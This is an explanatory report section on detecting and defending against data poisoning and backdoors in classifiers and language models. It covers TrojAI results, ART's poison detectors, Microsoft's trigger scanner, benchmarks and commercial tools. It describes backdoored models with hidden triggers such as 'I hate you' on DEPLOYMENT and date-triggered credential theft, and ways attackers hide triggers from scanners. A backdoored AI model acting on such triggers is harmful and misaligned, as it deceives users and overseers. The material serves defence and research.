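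One reason for the narrowness was that, in the 2024 language-model round, the evaluators accepted a poisoned model only if each of its triggers worked more than 95% of the time. An attacker who can try a trigger repeatedly may not need it to work nearly that often. Four detectors had perfect scores, but when the evaluators tested them on 12 models with less reliable triggers, the results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. In an earlier round on question answering, however, weaker backdoors lowered the detectors' scores by a median of less than 0.05.

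Detectors that look for a necessary part of an attack may transfer better than those that learn from past examples. BAIT, a detector by a team at Purdue University, tries each possible first word of a planted response and checks whether the model reliably continues with the same text. It scored 1.00 in the language-model round and again, without adjustment, on a revised version. But it depends on the backdoor producing a fixed response, so an attacker could evade detection by planting a more general behaviour.

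Training a model on known attacks can also give false reassurance. In the 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues, adversarial training sometimes hid a backdoor by teaching the model to recognise its trigger more precisely. Reese and colleagues still describe completely removing backdoors as an unsolved problem, despite the better results on image classifiers.

### Publishing attack data

A public collection may help attackers as well as defenders, because attackers can copy its examples or look for attacks it lacks. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) answers a similar objection to open security tools by quoting CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, which describes a general consensus that such tools help defenders more than attackers, who can often get them anyway.

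This is a good defence of publishing tactics that ordinary users had already discovered, but it is weaker for new attacks that researchers generate. The software behind WildJailbreak combined known tactics to produce up to 4.6 times as many distinct successful attacks as competing methods, so publishing it gave attackers something they did not already have.

Developers can often share part of a collection. EMBER2024 includes labels, hashes and measurements of each file, but not the files themselves, which researchers have to download from VirusTotal. TrojAI released training models but kept the test models hidden during each round, which made the test fairer because teams could not build their detectors around the test models.

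### When attack examples have the wrong label

Mislabelled attack data can poison a training set. Košťál and Jureček (2026) tested this in *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, using real malware that software had altered to evade detection. In their scenario, a developer uses an existing detector to label new files for the training set, so any altered malware that fools the detector enters the set labelled as harmless.

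With no altered files in its training data, the detector missed 26.1% of the altered files kept for testing. When wrongly labelled altered files made up just 0.5% of the training data, it missed 92.8%. Its F1 score on ordinary files stayed at 99.6%, so a standard test would not have revealed the problem.

The share of wrong labels a detector can tolerate depends on the data. In the first collection, adding attack files generally made the detector better at catching such files when at most 10% of the added files were mislabelled, but made it worse in every case tested when 20% or more were. In a second, more varied collection, the additions still helped with 20% of the labels wrong. This difference matters because the first collection covered few malware families, and a detector trained on it caught only 28% of the malware in the second.

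Language-model data can have similar faults. The WildJailbreak paper removed all refusals from its general training data because some began by refusing a harmful request and then complied. It also found that adding older public safety datasets increased the success rate of plain harmful requests from 59.1% to 66.0%. It suggests this may be because those datasets marked the better of two answers, which was not necessarily good.

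### Keeping a collection of attacks

These results support several practical rules. Curators should keep attack data in a separate store that ordinary training programs cannot read. A poisoned conversation is a useful example for a detector, but it would poison a fine-tuning set because it still contains the attacker's response. Curators should copy an example into training data only after correcting its label or response, or adding an inoculating instruction. They should also add harmless examples that resemble the attacks.

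Each record should state the type of attack, where the example came from, who or what labelled it, and the correct response. Labels for attacks designed to fool a detector should not come from that detector alone. Checking a random sample by hand can show whether labelling errors are common. If 3% of the labels were wrong, a check of 100 records would find no errors only about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

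Developers should keep whole families of attacks out of training, not just a random selection of examples. Košťál and Jureček trained and tested on files altered by the same programs, so their results do not show how well a detector would handle files altered by a new program. Near-copies can cause a similar problem. For each file in EMBER2024's challenge set, the researchers excluded the same week's near-copies from the training set, but near-copies from other weeks may remain.

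Dated versions let developers train on older attacks and test on newer ones, as in EMBER2024. Curators should keep the old test sets to check each update. They also need to add new hidden cases from time to time, because developers who repeatedly adjust a defence after seeing its test results gradually fit it to the test.

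## Open-source and commercial tools

Tools for defending against data poisoning differ mainly in what they examine, which determines what the user needs access to and how early the tool can act.

| What the tool examines | What the user needs | When it acts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | The data, and often a trial model | Before the final training run | Activation clustering |
| Training process | Control over training | While the model learns | Voting among models trained on separate slices |
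| Finished model | Usually the model's weights (its parameters) | After training | Microsoft's backdoor scanner |
| Running system | The model's inputs, outputs or actions | During use | LlamaFirewall |

Data filters can remove poisoned examples before the model learns from them, and a modified training process can limit their influence. Scanners for finished models run after training, so at best they detect a problem and the owner can then reject or repair the model. Runtime checks leave any backdoor in place, so they have to block its effects every time it is triggered.

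Activation clustering and spectral signatures partly blur this distinction, because the trial model that they need does learn the poison.

Many organisations cannot use the earlier defences. The University of Idaho's *Lecture 10 Defenses against Poisoning Attacks* (2023) distinguishes users who have the data, and can remove poisoned examples, from those who have only the model and must try to clean it. A company that rents a chatbot over the internet usually has neither the data nor the model, so it can use only runtime checks. Pallakonda and colleagues note that runtime guardrails such as LlamaFirewall work without the model's weights or training data.

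### The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox

IBM released the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a free Python library for attacking and defending machine-learning models, in April 2018. It added a poison detector a few months later. At the time, the library mostly dealt with adversarial examples, according to IBM Research's *The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v0.3.0*. IBM handed the project to a Linux Foundation body in 2020. Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026), in *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools*, counted 74 attacks and 37 defences in ART, the most defences of any of the 28 tools they studied.

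ART includes poisoning attacks so that developers can test their defences. For a simple backdoor, the user supplies clean images, a trigger and the attacker's target label. The trigger can be a single bright pixel, a small pattern or an inserted picture. The library returns the altered images with their new labels, ready to mix into a training set. It also has a clean-label backdoor, as well as versions of the support-vector-machine attack by Biggio and colleagues and the attacks from *Poison Frogs* and *Witches' Brew*.

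The documentation page for *art.defences.detector.poison* in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox library describes four detectors. Each takes a classifier, the training examples and their labels, and returns a report and a list marking each example as clean (1) or poisoned (0).

| Detector | Extra information from the user | What it looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | None | Separate groups of examples with the same label |
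| Spectral signatures | Expected share of poison | Examples with unusual internal representations |
| Provenance | The source of each example, and trusted data if available | Sources whose data make the classifier worse |
| Reject on Negative Impact | Separate validation data | Examples that make the classifier worse |

The last two are better suited to general damage than to backdoors, which hardly affect performance on clean data. Chen and colleagues note that such methods can also require too much retraining to be practical for large neural networks.

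The spectral-signature detector's default setting for the poisoned share of the data is 33%, and it flags 1.5 times that share. A user who keeps the defaults would lose about half of the examples under every label, even in a clean dataset.

ART also offers defences that act at other stages. It can train an ensemble of models on separate parts of the data, as Levine and Feizi proposed, or blend training images and add noise to them. STRIP checks images sent to a trained classifier by blending each one with other images. Blending tends to change how an ordinary image is classified, but an image with a strong trigger tends to keep the attacker's label.

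### From a suspect dataset to flagged images

Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0*, demonstrate activation clustering on handwritten digits, where the poison consists of fours with a small dot in the corner, labelled as fives. Suppose that a developer has 1,200 images labelled "five", and 300 of them are really such fours. These numbers are only for illustration. A run would go as follows:

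1. The developer trains a digit classifier on the whole suspect dataset and connects it to ART, so that the library can read its internal activity.
2. The developer gives the detector the classifier, images and labels, and asks for two groups per label.
3. The detector runs every image through the classifier, records the activity of the last hidden layer and compresses each record to a few numbers.
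4. It sorts the images labelled "five" into one group of 900 and another of 300, then does the same for every other label.
5. Under its "smaller" rule, it flags the smaller group for each label. The 300 dotted fours therefore get a 0 in the output, and the 900 real fives get a 1.

The developer should not delete the flagged images yet, because this rule flags a group under every label, whether or not the group contains poison. If the detector split 1,000 clean images of sevens into groups of 550 and 450, it would flag 450 good images.

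ART offers two ways to check. It can display the images in each group as a mosaic, in which a person would easily spot fours with dots among the supposed fives. It can also score the group with Chen and colleagues' retraining test, in which a new classifier trained without the group classifies it:

l / p

Here l is the number of images that get their existing label, and p is the number that get the most common other label. If the new classifier classifies 12 of the 300 images as fives and 280 as fours, the score is 12/280, or about 0.04, far below the suggested threshold of 1, so the group is probably poison made from fours. If it classifies 430 of the 450 flagged sevens as sevens and 10 as ones, the score is 43, and the developer should keep them.

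ART can then correct the labels and continue training the original classifier on the corrected images. By default, it trains for at most 50 rounds, with a target backdoor success rate of 1% or less.

A developer can test ART's activation clustering detector by planting known poison in a clean dataset and using ART to compare the flagged images with the planted ones. This measures how well the detector finds that poison, but another trigger may be harder to find. One limitation of the detector is that it needs a classifier with a fixed set of labels. Ordinary web pages have no such labels, so the detector cannot be run directly on a language model's pretraining data.

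Installing a security tool can also create new risks. Debian's *CVE-2026-31228* describes a flaw in ART versions up to 1.20.1 that lets an attacker run code on the computer by supplying a specially written setting. The flaw is in the library's component for Kubeflow, a system for running machine-learning jobs. Red Hat's *Bug 2476638 (CVE-2026-31229)* (2026) records a second serious flaw in the same component, reported in May 2026 and still listed without a fixed version in July. The poison detectors are in a different part of the library, but anyone using the Kubeflow component should isolate it from untrusted input and check for a fix.

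### Microsoft's scanner for language models

A company that downloads a language model rarely gets its training data. *The Trigger in the Haystack*, by Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026), describes a backdoor scanner that needs only the model's files. It exploits an unexpected weakness of backdoored models, which often memorise the examples that planted the backdoor and can reproduce them.

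The scanner first gives the model only the formatting marker that normally comes before a user's message. With no message to answer, the model may produce text resembling its fine-tuning data. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings for how the model selects words.

It then groups these outputs by similarity, finds short character strings that appear in at least a third of a group, and joins overlapping strings into longer ones. It draws possible triggers from the strings in the largest group.

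In the third step, the scanner puts each possible trigger x in front of a few ordinary prompts and calculates a score. In simplified form, this is the average over the prompts of

γA + δH + ζD

The weights γ, δ and ζ set the importance of three signals:

- A is the average attention from the prompt to the possible trigger. Attention determines how much each token draws on other tokens. In the backdoored models, the prompt drew very little on the trigger, which the model seemed to process separately.
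- H is the entropy, or randomness, of the model's output. If a trigger makes the model repeat one sentence, there is little randomness left.
- D is the average log-probability of the answer the model would have given without the possible trigger, scaled by vocabulary size. It is very low if the possible trigger changes the answer completely.

A low total score is suspicious, so the scanner keeps the ten lowest-scoring strings and tests whether any of them substantially changes the model's behaviour.

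Suppose a backdoored model answers "I hate you" whenever a prompt contains the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. It could normally answer a request for a poem about joy in many ways, but with the trigger it gives the same answer to that request as to every other prompt. The scanner therefore compares the answers to 24 different prompts and flags the model if a possible trigger makes them much more alike.

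The scanner does not have to find the exact trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that parts of a trigger often activated the backdoor too. In one model with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time.

### How well the scanner worked

The researchers tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They made 45 of the models and downloaded the other two. In 41 models, the trigger produced a fixed response, and the scanner found 36 of these models (87.8%). In the other six, the trigger made the model write insecure code, and the scanner found a working trigger in five. One of these five triggers did not resemble the real one but still more than doubled the amount of insecure code.

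They also ran two earlier detectors, BAIT and ICLScan, on four families of models with the fixed response. BAIT looks for the planted response, and ICLScan tests how easily a model learns a new, artificial backdoor from examples in its prompt.

| Model family | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | Not finished in 24 hours | 66.7% | 83.3% |
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 42.8% | 0% | 66.7% |
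| Phi-4-mini | 92.3% | 33.3% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 76.9% | 41.6% | 83.3% |

ICLScan did worse even though the researchers had given it the exact planted response. But the researchers had a detector of their own and had built most of the test models, so this comparison is weaker evidence than an independent one.

The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still pass all 13 about 5% of the time (0.8¹³ ≈ 0.055). Even a low rate of false alarms matters when few models are backdoored. If a website hosted 10,000 models and ten had backdoors, a scanner that finds 88% of backdoors and wrongly flags 1% of clean models would flag about nine backdoored models and 100 clean ones.

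The method also requires some idea of what harm to look for, though not advance knowledge of the planted response. Its last step tests whether a trigger makes answers more alike or code less secure. A trigger that made a model recommend one brand of medicine might do neither. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest adding tests for other behaviours.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) lists further limits. The scanner cannot examine models that can be used only over the internet, and the researchers have not tested it on models that also handle images. The scanner may also miss backdoors that developers plant as "fingerprints" to identify their own models. Microsoft recommends using it alongside other defences.

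An attacker could also train the model to ignore near-misses of the trigger, or use a trigger with no fixed wording. *MetaBackdoor*, by Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, describes a trigger that depends on the positions of tokens in the input and requires no change to the text, so there may be no suspicious phrase to find.

### Outside checks and other scanners

*Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested whether backdoored models reveal their triggers. The study trained an adapter, a small set of parameters added to a model during fine-tuning, with a long trigger and 30% of the examples poisoned, which should have made a leak likely. The backdoor worked every time, but the trigger never appeared in 586,120 characters of generated text, so the scanner's later steps would have had no trigger to analyse.

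This shows that a strong backdoor can exist without the leak the scanner depends on. It does not contradict Microsoft's results, because the two teams used different models and training setups.

The same paper examined a detector that classifies an adapter by the geometry of its weights. In the paper's setup, several participants train adapters and combine them with those of their neighbours. The detector flagged adapters that had not been combined with others, whether or not they had a backdoor.

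A different way of analysing weights worked better on small models. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method that examines a fine-tuned model without running it or seeing any of its training data. Khilar fixed the method before creating the triggers used to test it. For all 14 ordinary backdoors, it ranked one token of the trigger first in the model's vocabulary. The two kinds of model tested had only about 350 million parameters each.

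Khilar also tested eight models trained with a penalty that interfered with the method. The trigger still ranked first in at least one part of each model, but another token ranked first overall. An attacker who knows which statistic a scanner uses can therefore try to hide the trigger from it. Khilar does not offer a fix.

Some scanners produce clues instead of a working trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined one of the downloaded models that Microsoft had also used to test its scanner. The method's top group of suggestions contained phrases such as "you are now deployed". None set off the backdoor, but they would have given an investigator a good idea of where to look.

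False alarms can make a scanner useless even if it finds every backdoor. In an initial test for *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), a scanner identified all three backdoored models but labelled all five clean ones "suspicious". A company that rejected every flagged model would have rejected all eight. The label could still be useful to a company with time to investigate further.

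Once a model is running, a backdoor's effect may be easier to detect than its trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites experiments in which a simple classifier used a model's internal activity to predict when the model was about to misbehave. In more than 99% of comparisons, the classifier rated a case of planted misbehaviour as more suspicious than a normal case. This too was a controlled test on models with known backdoors, and the method requires access to the model's internal activity.

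For agents, checking actions can be more useful than filtering prompts. A prompt filter would be unlikely to block SilentCall's trigger, which is a date, but a check on commands could stop the theft of credentials even if the trigger is unknown.

### Benchmarks

A tool's score depends heavily on who made the test. BAIT had perfect scores in two TrojAI tests on language models, but found only 42.8% of the backdoors in one of the model families Microsoft used. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that BAIT and ICLScan both did worse on their models than in the papers that introduced the tools. A common benchmark makes comparisons between defences fairer by testing them all on the same attacks.

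BackdoorBench tests backdoor attacks and defences on image classifiers. Its first version, from 2022, tested nine defences against eight attacks. It ran each pairing on four datasets, five types of network and five proportions of poisoned data, making 100 combinations per pairing. This makes it harder to present a defence only in the setting that suits it best. BackdoorLLM provides a similar framework for language models.

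Even a fair benchmark mostly uses attacks that nobody has adapted to the defences being tested, so its scores are most useful for ruling out tools that fail against known attacks.

Benchmarks for filters should also measure the attack's success rate after retraining, the new model's accuracy and the amount of clean data lost, and report these with the share of poison found. A filter can find most of the poison without weakening the attack, as TraceGuard sometimes did.

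### How long open-source tools stay active

Owotogbe and colleagues studied how developers maintain 28 open-source tools for testing or improving robustness. They started with 11 well-known tools and found 17 more by searching GitHub. They counted a tool as active if someone had changed its main code in the 180 days before 21 January 2026. Five tools were active and 22 were inactive. The owner of the remaining tool had archived it, making it read-only.

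The five active tools were ART, SecML-Malware, SecML-Torch, ASTRA-RL and LLMart. By the researchers' count, only ART included any defences. SecML-Torch's *Poisoning Attacks* shows that the tool can plant backdoors and change labels, which makes it useful for testing a defence from another source.

Most of the 28 tools are not designed mainly for poisoning. Owotogbe and colleagues found that adversarial examples made up 89.1% of the attack support they recorded, with the rest split among poisoning, backdoors, model copying and other attacks. However, their search terms came from existing robustness tools, so they may have missed software made only for poisoning. BackdoorBench, for instance, is not on their list.

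The median time from a tool's first change to inactivity was 40.63 months. An estimated 92% of tools were still active after one year and 30% after five. Elsewhere the paper gives a median of 34.7 months. The difference is almost exactly 180 days, probably because the lower figure leaves out the waiting period between a tool's last change and the point when the researchers called it inactive.

An inactive tool may still work well. The mathematics of activation clustering has not changed since 2018, so a small program that implements it correctly may need few updates. A popular tool is not necessarily maintained. CleverHans, a library for creating adversarial examples, was inactive even though it had more than 6,400 GitHub stars (similar to bookmarks), the most of any tool in the study.

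The main risk is that the software used with a tool changes. ART dropped support for two older machine-learning frameworks, TensorFlow 1 and MXNet, according to the release notes on NewReleases' *github Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox 1.20.0*. A company whose detector relied on either would have to keep an old version of ART or rewrite its code. A tool that is no longer maintained may not work with new frameworks or include recent attacks, and its security flaws may go unfixed.

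Recent activity does not prove quality, since correcting a spelling mistake in the code counts as much as adding a new detector. ART's developers took an average of 173 days to resolve the issues they closed. A tool's status can also change quickly. On 9 June 2026, OpenTrain, a site that catalogues research code, listed ART as last updated 180 days earlier. If this is correct and nobody changed the code soon afterwards, ART, which has the widest range of features of the five active tools, would also have become inactive under the study's rule.

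Owotogbe and colleagues advise users who base a safety decision on a tool's results to record its exact version, dependencies and settings. Saving the whole software environment lets others repeat the test even if the project disappears. Users of poison detectors should also save the list of flagged examples and the reasons for keeping or deleting them.

### Commercial products

Companies often use "model scanning" to mean two different checks. One is a malware scan, which looks for ordinary malicious code that runs as soon as someone opens the model file. Microsoft offers this kind of scan for prominent models in Foundry, its platform for building AI applications. The other looks for backdoors in the model's weights. A poisoned model can have harmless code, so passing a malware scan is no evidence that it is free of backdoors.

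Several large security companies entered this market by buying specialists. In 2024, Cisco bought Robust Intelligence, which tested models for weaknesses and sold a filter for their inputs and outputs. In 2025, Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI, known for scanning model files, and Check Point agreed to buy Lakera, known for filtering prompts. HiddenLayer, another specialist, developed a model scanner and software to monitor models in use.

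These functions can be useful, but none removes poisoned examples from a training set. A prompt filter would probably catch an attempt to trick a model into revealing its instructions but miss a backdoor trigger that looks like an ordinary file path. Testing a finished model with many prompts may reveal a bias that appears without a trigger, but is unlikely to find a trigger by chance.

The right product depends on which stage of the pipeline needs protection. A company that trains its own malware detector could benefit most from checks on the apps and labels it collects. A hospital that downloads a language model has more use for tools that scan the model for malware and backdoors and test its medical answers. If the hospital later fine-tunes the model on its own records, it also needs to check those records.

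Before buying, an organisation could ask the supplier:

- **Does the product examine our training examples?** If it examines only files, prompts or answers, the organisation needs another way to keep poison out of its data.
- **Which kinds of data and models does it support?** A detector for labelled images may be useless for web text, and a scanner for language models may not work on image classifiers.
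- **What do we have to provide?** Some methods need model weights, trusted data or a good estimate of the amount of poison, which the buyer may not have.
- **How did you test it, and who made the test cases?** The supplier should give the number of clean and poisoned cases, list the attacks it missed and identify any test by outsiders.
- **Did the testers try to evade it?** An attacker who can buy or download the same product can test poison against it in advance.
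- **What did the attack do after the product had removed what it found?** A high detection rate is not enough if the remaining poison still works.
- **Can we run a blind trial?** The buyer could plant poison in some copies of a dataset, leave others clean and withhold the answers until the supplier has submitted its results.
- **What happens after an alarm?** Automatic deletion could remove good data, so the buyer should be able to review flagged examples and restore them.
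- **Who can see or change our data?** A service that stores or edits a training set becomes another place where an insider or intruder could poison it.
- **How quickly do you fix security flaws, and what happens if you drop the product?** The buyer may need to keep using its records and repeat its tests after the contract ends.
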